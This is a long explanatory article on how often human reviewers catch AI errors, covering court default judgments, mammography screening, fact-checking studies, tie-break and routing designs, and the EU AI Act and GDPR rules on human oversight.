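A study of court files shows how well people can do when the AI points them to the evidence. US courts can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, so court staff often have to notice defects in a claim themselves, with about four minutes per case.

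Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of cases, the claim had a defect that should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the amount should have been lower, and in 32%, the creditor should have had to correct the paperwork before the court granted the judgment.

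The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each of seven legal requirements, it suggested whether the case met the requirement, quoted the relevant passages and linked to their pages. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Each group completed 204 reviews, or 1,428 decisions about single requirements. The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by about a quarter.

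The published figures for each requirement make it possible to work out which errors remained:

| Errors in 1,428 decisions | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed | 22 | 14 |
| Valid requirements rejected | 145 | 77 |
| **Total** | **167** | **91** |

Most of the improvement came from fewer mistaken objections. A mistaken objection mainly wastes the creditor's and the court's time, whereas a missed defect can leave someone with a debt judgment they should not have received. Missed defects also fell, by about a third, but from a total of only 89, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

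Ten of the 14 defects that students still missed with the assistant concerned two requirements. Seven were in the evidence for the debtor's address, where unaided students had missed six, and three were in the chain of companies that had bought and resold the debt. Students missed half of the defects in that chain with or without the assistant. Worledge and colleagues note that checking the chain takes more reasoning than looking up a date or an amount, so a quotation may help less.

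The assistant alone would have made about 106 errors on the same decisions. Students who used it made fewer errors than either the assistant or unaided students (complementarity), although the advantage over the assistant could be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. For some requirements, they over-relied on it and accepted wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly, but this happened in only a few cases for each of these requirements.

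Worledge and colleagues designed the quotations to make checking easier, and they cite earlier research in which verifiable evidence reduced over-reliance. Their own experiment can't show that the quotations were responsible, because no group received the recommendations without quotations.

They also tested whether the assistant treated defendants differently depending on their names. In 155 cases, they replaced the defendant's name with names that people associate with women or men and with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups, and statistical tests ruled out differences of two points or more. The experiment did not cover the decisions students made after seeing the assistant's recommendations, or other clues to a defendant's background, such as an address or a record of purchases.

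The results might be worse in a busy court. The students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, and they objected much more readily than the court had. The court had rejected none of the requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. Staff who seldom object might also be slower to overrule an assistant that wrongly approves a claim.

### Which reviewers catch more

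Reviewers differ widely in how many errors they catch, partly because of expertise. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists did much better than less experienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The meiosis example shows that general teaching experience cannot replace knowledge of the subject.

About 1,200 of the participants who checked emissions figures had answered questions about their views on AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, and their attitudes predicted both better than age, sex or ethnicity did. More sceptical participants also rejected more of the correct figures.

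This finding may not justify organisations choosing sceptical reviewers. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on seven figures, four of which were wrong, and suspicion improves accuracy when the AI is wrong that often. Suppose a sceptic rejects 80% of wrong figures and 20% of correct ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60% and 10%. The table shows how often each would be right.

| Share of AI figures that are wrong | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
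|---|---|---|
| Four in seven | 80% | 73% |
| One in twenty | 80% | 88.5% |

With the more accurate AI, the sceptical reviewer still catches more errors but makes more mistakes overall. This reviewer would be the better choice only if missing an error does much more damage than rejecting correct advice.

Skill can also bring a reviewer's judgements closer to the AI's. Face recognition software often suggests a match, and a person then decides whether the two faces belong to the same individual. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study led by David Dobolyi, in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face recognition test. The researchers compared people's judgements with those of six face recognition systems, which generally agreed most with the people who had scored highest on the test.

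Two accurate judges agree often simply because both are usually right, so skilled people's higher agreement with the software doesn't mean they are worse at catching its errors. If the software is right on 95% of pairs and its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's, a reviewer who is right on 90% of pairs will agree with it on 86%, and one who is right on 70% will agree on 68%. The more skilled reviewer will also catch 90% of the software's errors, compared with 70% for the other. That advantage would shrink if skilled people and the software tended to make mistakes on the same faces, and agreement rates alone can't show whether they do.

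Dobolyi concludes that organisations should measure how good their reviewers are, as they would measure an AI, because an average person may be no better than the software. The reviewers' errors may also depend on whose faces they compare. People and software sometimes agreed to different degrees on Black and white faces, and these differences varied from one system to another. A reviewer who works well with one system may therefore be worse at checking another.

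### Cancers that screening still misses

Most of these experiments involve planted errors or a few hours of work, but a large Swedish trial shows which errors remained when radiologists used AI in routine breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening.

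In the trial's standard-procedure group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also supported the radiologists as they read. The trial therefore changed both the advice and how many radiologists read a scan, so its results can't separate their effects.

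Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031, according to the medical reference service epocrates). Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that were found later, between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some were visible on the earlier scan and some had probably not yet developed, so not all are reading errors. The figures in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, except for the totals, which follow from the published rates.

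| Interval cancers | With AI | Standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 82 | about 93 | −12% |
| Invasive (spread into surrounding tissue) | 75 | 89 | −16% |
| Stage T2 or higher (mostly tumours over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 | −21% |
| Not luminal A, the subtype with the best outlook | 43 | 59 | −27% |

The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with effects from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Chance could also explain each of the differences in size, stage and subtype, based on a rough calculation from the counts.

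The breakdown is still useful because the total could have stayed similar while the number of large or aggressive interval cancers rose. This could have happened if the AI had helped radiologists find many slow-growing cancers but drawn their attention away from dangerous ones. There is no sign of that here, as cancers other than luminal A made up about 52% of interval cancers with AI and 63% without it.

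The number of cancers detected rose by more than the number missed fell. The published percentages imply that screening with AI found about 76 more cancers than screening without it (338 versus 262), but that interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may help some women, but others may receive treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

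The trial also does not show how often radiologists caught the AI's own errors. Working that out would require knowing, for each interval cancer, what score the AI gave the earlier scan and whether the cancer was already visible on it. If a cancer was visible on a scan scored below 10, usually only one radiologist would have had the chance to notice it, instead of two under the standard procedure.

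## Can review be arranged so that people catch more?

Several ways of rearranging review make final decisions more accurate, mostly because people wrongly override fewer of the AI's correct answers. There is much less evidence that any of them helps people catch more of the AI's errors.

Judging a remedy requires measuring how it changes both the catch rate and the errors reviewers introduce, because anything that makes reviewers more suspicious tends to raise both. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, a drop of about 1.1 points in reviewers' accuracy on correct advice cancels out a ten-point rise in the catch rate.

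### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who must answer before seeing the AI's advice can't use it as a starting point. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested steps like this, which they call cognitive forcing because the steps make people work through the case themselves. They found that such steps can reduce over-reliance. Shi and colleagues suggest deciding first as a possible remedy for the drop in catch rates they observed.

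*Beyond AI advice* has data on how people respond to advice after reaching their own answer. Its ten datasets include diagnoses of skin cancer, judgements of deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. In five of the underlying studies, the same people judged each case first without advice and then with it. For the others, the researchers estimated people's reactions by comparing separate groups. When the AI disagreed with them, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right.

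People who hold on to their answers avoid many of the AI's mistakes but also keep many of their own. Suppose a person working alone is right on 75% of two-option cases, and an AI that makes unrelated errors is right on 80%. At the rates above, the person would catch 60% of the AI's errors and be right on 83.5% of the cases the AI gets right. Their final accuracy would be 79%, which is better than working alone but slightly worse than the AI.

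These figures include no comparison with people who saw the advice immediately, so they can't show that deciding first made people keep their own answers. The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues did make that comparison, and physicians who decided first caught fewer errors in the final block than those who saw the advice immediately (52% against 65%). With only 24 physicians in each group, the true difference could be much smaller. Deciding first makes disagreements with the AI visible, but these physicians had read that it was 96% accurate, which gave them a reason to defer to it.

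Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, also start with the person's answer but put the constraints on the AI. The person lists the answers they consider possible, and the AI replies with its own list. In the simplest version, the user sets two limits, ε and δ:

P(right answer missing from the AI's list | it was on the person's list) ≤ ε

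P(right answer missing from the AI's list | it was not on the person's list) ≤ δ

A low ε stops the AI from removing right answers the person already had, and a low δ makes it add ones the person missed. The full version allows several rounds of conversation and adjusts the AI's lists after each case. It kept errors within the chosen limits in a simulated medical task and in a picture-reasoning task with online participants. Changing the limits predictably changed people's accuracy.

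The method limits what the AI may leave out, but the person can still pick a wrong answer from the list. The method also needs the right answer after every case, which is seldom available in hiring.

### Warnings and prompts

Telling reviewers that the AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. Vicente and Matute tested the wording of such a message on 175 university students, using the same kind of tissue pictures as in their work on inherited mistakes. Some students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others read that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The message about errors did more than the message about accuracy to stop students from following wrong advice and adopting the AI's mistakes, even though both messages contain the same information.

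Wording may not always have this effect. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Kim and Song in which both kinds of message made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

The benefit can also be small. In Vicente and Matute's online experiment that included a group without AI advice, a general warning raised the share of errors people caught by three percentage points while the AI was advising them.

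The tissue task also can't show the harm a warning can do. People could classify the pictures almost perfectly by themselves, so a warning that made them ignore the AI completely would look like a success. In work where people need the AI's help, the same distrust would lead to more introduced errors.

In a 2026 randomised trial with 72 physicians and six cases, Qazi and colleagues tested whether a behavioural nudge (a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices) helps people catch more errors in AI advice. Such a nudge is a clear improvement only if physicians reject more of the flawed recommendations without also rejecting more of the sound ones.

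### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Reviewers may need an AI's help to find information but not to draw the conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) separated these two kinds of help in a study of fact-checking at Google DeepMind. The study used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

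The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the valid runs agreed. Their main comparison covers the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI was right on 60.5% of these.

Separate groups of online raters, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

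| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw quotations but no verdict made over a quarter fewer errors on the sentences the AI got right than raters who saw no AI output. Their catch rate was 2.5 points higher, which could easily be chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict made about half as many errors on those sentences as raters who saw no AI output, but their catch rate was about 16 points lower. Both groups that saw AI output had read several warnings that it could be misleading.

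Selecting quotations seems to have mattered, because search results without that selection made no clear difference. A "debate" version, in which raters saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, also made no clear difference. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored the debate because it was so long.

Paying raters for accuracy did not remove the harm from seeing the AI's verdict. In another comparison, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, a borderline significant change. But raters with the same bonus who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters.

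The AI's quotations can be right even when its verdict is wrong. If it found the right passage but misread it, a rater who sees only the passage can still reach the right answer. The software also checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. An AI that invented its quotations, or chose only those that supported one side, could presumably mislead people even without giving a verdict.

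Showing the AI's recommendation does not always hurt error detection this much, though. The court-file assistant that Worledge and colleagues built showed its recommendation beside the quotations, and the students still caught most of its mistakes.

All forms of help made raters slower. They took longest with search results alone, and they also took much longer with selected quotations than with no help. Shi and colleagues likewise found that spending much more time did not consistently make people more accurate.

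The benefit also disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. An organisation that tests a review screen on new staff could therefore reach a different conclusion if it repeated the test a few months later.

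Showing people several possible answers is another way to avoid pushing them towards one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people the model's two most likely answers, with an explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were right and by 5.3 points when they were wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

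Shi and colleagues later got a worse result than this with up to three candidates, when people's accuracy fell sharply where the model was wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used hard questions, which people answered correctly only 28% of the time without help, so bad suggestions could turn few right answers into wrong ones.

### A second person who breaks ties

The surest way to keep the AI from influencing a person's judgement is never to show them its advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure in which a person and an AI decide each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's advice.

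Its accuracy is easy to work out if there are two options and all errors are unrelated. Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI. The final decision is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: *ha*
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: *h*(1 − *a*)*h*
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: (1 − *h*)*ah*

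Adding these gives

accuracy = h² + 2ha(1 − h)

If people are right 75% of the time, the results are as follows:

| AI alone | With the tie-break | Cases that need a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 35% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 92% | 27.5% |

In general, the procedure is more accurate than the AI alone only if

a < h²/(h² + (1 − h)²)

The limit is 69% for people who are right 60% of the time, 90% for people who are right 75% of the time, and almost 99% for people who are right 90% of the time.

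The tie-break improves accuracy even though it catches fewer of the AI's errors than one person working alone. The pair catches an AI error only if both people are right, so the catch rate is *h*², or 56% in this example, compared with 75% for one person alone. The gain comes from the cases the AI gets right. The pair overturns a correct AI answer only if both people are wrong, which happens in 6% of these cases, while one person alone would get 25% of them wrong.

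Real decisions show the same pattern. *Beyond AI advice* compares the tie-break with ordinary advice across its ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 human decisions. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to unaided people. Its first row is calculated from the published differences.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One person who sees the AI's advice | +5.5 points | −5.3 points |
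| Separate decisions with a tie-break | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |

Because the AI was usually right, the tie-break had higher overall accuracy than ordinary advice in every dataset. The differences ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and the smallest could be chance. But the tie-break is worse than ordinary advice if the AI's errors are the ones an organisation most wants to stop.

The tie-break also performed badly where people had little skill. It was clearly worse in three of 16 further comparisons with advice that came with explanations. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people could barely identify without help (51% accuracy).

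The researchers in these studies simulated tie-breaking by pairing decisions that people had already made, so nobody worked as a tie-breaker. Someone who knows that a case is disputed might look at it more carefully, or might guess that the first person and the AI disagreed because the case is a toss-up.

The comparison with ordinary advice is also uneven, because the tie-break needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases and ordinary advice never did. Some of the tie-break's advantage may therefore come from the extra opinion rather than from hiding the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues found that the procedure needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a majority vote of three people and was up to 10 points more accurate.

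The procedure works less well when people and the AI tend to make the same errors. In the same researchers' calculations, the tie-break can no longer beat both the AI alone and the vote of three when people's decisions overlap heavily with each other's and with the AI's.

The catch rate also falls. The unaided groups in Shi and colleagues' study were right on about 37% of Sonnet's errors. If two people each independently had that chance of being right, both would be right on about 13% of the errors. People tend to find the same cases difficult, so the real figure would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 37%.

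Using an expert as the tie-breaker can recover part of the catch rate. If the first person is right 75% of the time, the expert 95% and the AI 80%, the catch rate rises from 56% to 71% and overall accuracy from 86% to 93%. In the real data, pairing people with a tie-breaker from the best third made them between 5.6 and 17 points more accurate than giving them AI advice. The weakest people gained most. With a tie-breaker from the worst third, they did one to three points worse than with advice.

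An organisation that considers missed dangers worse than false alarms could drop the tie-breaker and act whenever either the person or the AI raises an alarm. The person then catches 75% of the dangers that the AI misses. Suppose the person is right on 75% of both dangerous and safe cases, and the AI on 80% of both. Then 5% of dangerous cases would be missed, compared with 14% under the tie-break. However, false alarms would rise from 14% to 40% of safe cases.

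### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Organisations can also save reviewers' time by routing, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

In the fact-checking study, it was good enough to help. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Jain and colleagues then replaced its verdict on the 280 doubtful sentences with a majority vote of people, which raised accuracy to 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of errors:

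| Errors | AI alone | Unaided people on doubtful sentences | People with quotations on doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 doubtful sentences | 111 | 80 | 43 |
| 1,638 confident sentences | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| **Total** | **236** | **205** | **168** |

More than half of the AI's errors were on sentences that no person would see, so reviewers could not catch them. With the best version, these unseen errors make up about three quarters of the errors that remain. Even perfect reviewers could raise accuracy only to 93.5%.

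The gains may be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. The raters who saw quotations also included people who had practised in earlier rounds. In the later round with more experienced raters, quotations added almost nothing to the accuracy of routing, which was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations.

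Routing worked less well on more varied tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that it raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the model's confidence was little help in identifying them.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–model pairs. Routing items to either the people or the model averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate of the two alone, even when each combination used the routing rule that worked best on the test items. Someone who always knew whether to trust the unaided group or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

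The confidence scores were too weak a signal to get close to that. If you pick one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Gemini the figure is 68%. Rescaling the scores to better match actual accuracy did not necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

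Routing also didn't undo the harm from showing advice. When Shi and colleagues combined routing with advice, routing kept the model's answer on 60% to 70% of items. On items the model got wrong, the combined decisions were still 7.2 points less accurate with raters who had seen Sonnet's candidate answers than with unaided raters. With Gemini's subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

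They also tried routing questions by content instead of confidence. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read each question and chose whether a person or the AI should answer it, following rules based on the results of Xu, Dahmani and colleagues. On average, this scored about one point lower than the AI alone. It was around five points better on one set of deception tasks but seven points worse on the questions about different cultures, so a rule learned on one kind of work may fail on another.

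Routing by confidence could be especially risky if the AI's confident errors fall mostly on one group. If a hiring model confidently underrated applicants from one country, recruiters would never review those applicants and could not notice the pattern. Also sending reviewers a random sample of the confident cases would at least let them check some. In the fact-checking data, a sample of 160 confident sentences would contain about 12 errors.

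## How much protection does human review give?

If reviewers catch a fifth of an AI's errors, the other four fifths still affect people. Review can be worth having at that rate, but it can't do much to make an AI system safe.

Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right and *c* the catch rate. Then

uncaught AI errors per case = (1 − a)(1 − c)

Review therefore cuts the AI's errors by a factor of 1/(1 − c). The first two rows below use the rates Shi and colleagues found for raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers and for unaided raters.

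| Catch rate | AI errors left out of 100 | Errors cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | 79 | 1.26 |
| 36.7% | 63 | 1.58 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |

A reviewer who catches 20.6% of an AI's errors provides the same benefit as lowering the AI's error rate from 10% to 7.9%. Most reviewers cannot cut errors tenfold, which would require catching 90% of them. Even people who only had to compare digits with a table, in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, caught 82% of the errors, a 5.6-fold cut. These figures also leave out the errors that reviewers introduce.

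Human review can protect one group more than another. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors about each of two groups, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors about the first group and 10% of those about the second. That leaves 60 errors about the first group and 90 about the second, even though the AI made the same number about each.

### More cases can outweigh better accuracy

The number of uncaught errors also depends on how many cases the AI handles. Naito writes it as volume × error rate × (1 − detection rate). In this invented example, an office buys a better AI and uses it for three times as many cases:

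| Per year | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| AI error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| AI errors caught | 367 | 309 |
| AI errors uncaught | 633 | 1,191 |

The AI's error rate has halved, but uncaught errors have almost doubled. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of cases, since 950 errors would still have gone uncaught if the catch rate had stayed at 36.7%. With the lower catch rate, uncaught errors increase if the number of cases grows by more than 59%.

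The office may not notice, because it sees only the errors that reviewers catch, and those have fallen from 367 to 309. A manager could easily read the drop as a sign that everything is going well.

More cases also leave less time for each. At ten minutes per case, the old workload took about 1,700 hours a year. After the expansion, the same staff would have just over three minutes per case. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that reduce examiners' hours per application lead them to search less and grant more patents of lower validity. Hiring helps for a while, but a workload growing by 30% a year would offset a doubling of the staff in 2.6 years.

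Naito limits this argument to fields where anyone can submit material, such as patents, court filings and scientific papers. It doesn't apply to hospitals, for example, because faster writing by AI doesn't increase the number of patients.

The total may also not be the right thing to count. Each person in the example faces a lower risk than before (4.0% instead of 6.3%). If people working alone would otherwise have decided the extra 20,000 cases and made more mistakes, the expansion has reduced harm. But if nobody would have decided them, as when an employer starts screening people it didn't screen before, the extra errors are new harm.

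### Why separately measured failure rates mislead

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It can be misleading if it relies on testing the AI and the staff separately and multiplying their failure rates.

A safety case might estimate how often an AI and the staff reviewing its answers will both be wrong by multiplying their separate error rates. This is correct only if their errors are unrelated and the staff judge as well when they can see the AI's answer as when they can't. Neither condition held in the data from Shi and colleagues. Multiplying the error rates of Sonnet and unaided people would have given less than half the rate at which Sonnet and the people it advised were both wrong.

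Multiplying error rates as if reviewers' misses were independent overstates protection even more when reviewers are added. Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of cases and each reviewer misses 10% of its errors. With two reviewers, multiplication gives one uncaught error in 10,000 cases. But if no reviewer can spot a tenth of the AI's errors and every reviewer catches the rest, the second reviewer misses exactly what the first one missed, and the true rate is one in 1,000.

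The sound calculation measures each step on the cases that got past the earlier ones:

P(AI wrong) × P(first reviewer misses | AI wrong) × P(second misses | AI wrong, first missed)

The last term is the hardest to estimate, because few cases reach that stage. The estimates also go out of date when the AI is updated, because the new version makes different errors and may change how much people trust it.

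### What EU law expects of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

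The AI Act doesn't specify what share of errors human reviewers must catch. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much, since a general warning barely helped people catch errors in an online experiment by Vicente and Matute. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. The law does separately require organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

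The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If both people look at the same suggested match, they may still make the same mistake.

As of December 2026, the Article 14 duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an older screening tool for years without meeting the requirement.

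One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act*.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may use these decisions only in limited situations, such as with explicit consent, and even then the person affected can usually demand human intervention.

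Human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the reviewer has the power to examine the result on its merits and change it, and actually uses that power, according to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered how scores are used in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to a summary by the privacy association IAPP, the court ruled that an agency that calculates a credit score is itself making an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

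These rules may change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that national governments had agreed on their position for negotiations to amend the GDPR.

### What makes oversight meaningful

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' own privacy watchdog, goes further than the legal texts. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which is guidance rather than a legal interpretation, calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions instead of serving as a formality. It adopts four necessary conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues:

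- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer has the information needed to evaluate its decisions.
- The reviewer has the authority to overrule it in practice.
- The reviewer's intentions fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair.

Human review can fail even when reviewers have the power to overrule an algorithm. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded repayments from people on benefits, reviewers could stop a debt notice but had targets that rewarded them for the number they processed.

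Human review that meets all four conditions can still miss many errors. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists could see the scans, were free to reject the AI's suggestions, and presumably wanted to be right, but wrong suggestions still misled many of them. The conditions can help identify why review fails, but someone still has to measure whether it works.

Agreement rates are a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, and says this raises doubts about how independently they judged. But if such a tool were right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would also agree with it 95% of the time. A reviewer who approved 95% of its output at random would have the same agreement rate but catch only 5% of its errors.

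### Does requiring review do more harm than good?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In his view, people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, so a rule requiring review makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. A government agency can answer criticism by saying that a person always makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, while the agency and the company that sold the algorithm escape it.

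A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the concern about blame. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was watching a television show. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and, according to The Parliament Magazine, alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. The driver was clearly at fault, but US investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to keep the driver's attention on the road.

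Green would replace these policies with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then have to approve the plan through a democratic process.

*Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief on the draft AI Act, accepts much of the evidence but argues for keeping human review where it works. It cites as a success the child protection workers who overruled many wrong scores in the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues. The brief proposes mandatory tests for every high-risk use, which in their simplest form would compare the outcomes under human review with those the AI would have produced alone. Walter suggests randomised trials in the Parliament Magazine article. The final text of Article 14 does not include such tests.

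Walter and Green would both require evidence before anyone relies on a human reviewer, although Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon human oversight. They differ mainly on who decides. Walter would add this requirement to the technical checks that a product must pass, while Green also wants a public decision about whether to use the algorithm.

The two proposals differ on what to do after a failed test. Walter's brief would limit or prohibit human oversight, whereas the magazine article says that a system whose biases reviewers can't prevent should not go into use in its current form. The choice should depend on how well the reviewers and the AI each perform alone and whom their errors harm, so the test also needs a group of reviewers working without the AI.

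Walter also wants reviewers to learn how their past decisions turned out. In an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, an explanation of a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias, but their decisions didn't improve on average. Feedback on past decisions helped people both recognise the bias and make better decisions, though it is seldom available in hiring.

Defenders of human review also value benefits that an average catch rate doesn't measure, such as the chance to appeal. A person who contests a decision can point to a mistake and supply new evidence, so whoever hears the appeal has more information than a reviewer who sees only the file. Suppose an AI wrongly rejects 100 people and routine review catches 20 of these errors. If half of the other 80 people appeal and 60% of their appeals succeed, appeals correct another 24 errors. Review and appeals together then reduce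 wrongful rejections by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 1.25 for routine review alone.

But appeals protect only people who know that something went wrong and can act on it. Most people sued over debts in Los Angeles, for example, never respond to the lawsuit. Appeals also don't catch errors that nobody has a reason to contest at the time, such as a missed cancer.

Another reason for human review is accountability, because a named official, unlike an algorithm, can be asked to justify a decision. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the official had the time and information to decide differently. Otherwise, Green's objection applies, and the official is mainly there to take the blame. The EDPS recommends investigating why the system let an error through before asking why the reviewer didn't stop it.

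Review may also be most valuable in unusual cases that the AI's designers did not foresee. Reviewers who catch a small share of errors on average may still catch a large share in those cases, as long as they know something the AI doesn't. But long reliance on automation may also leave people least prepared for these cases. An organisation that keeps reviewers to handle unusual cases should test them on those cases separately.

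### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Airports already test their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally inserts a fictional weapon or other threat into the X-ray image of a bag, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. It is meant to keep screeners alert and to measure how well they detect threats.

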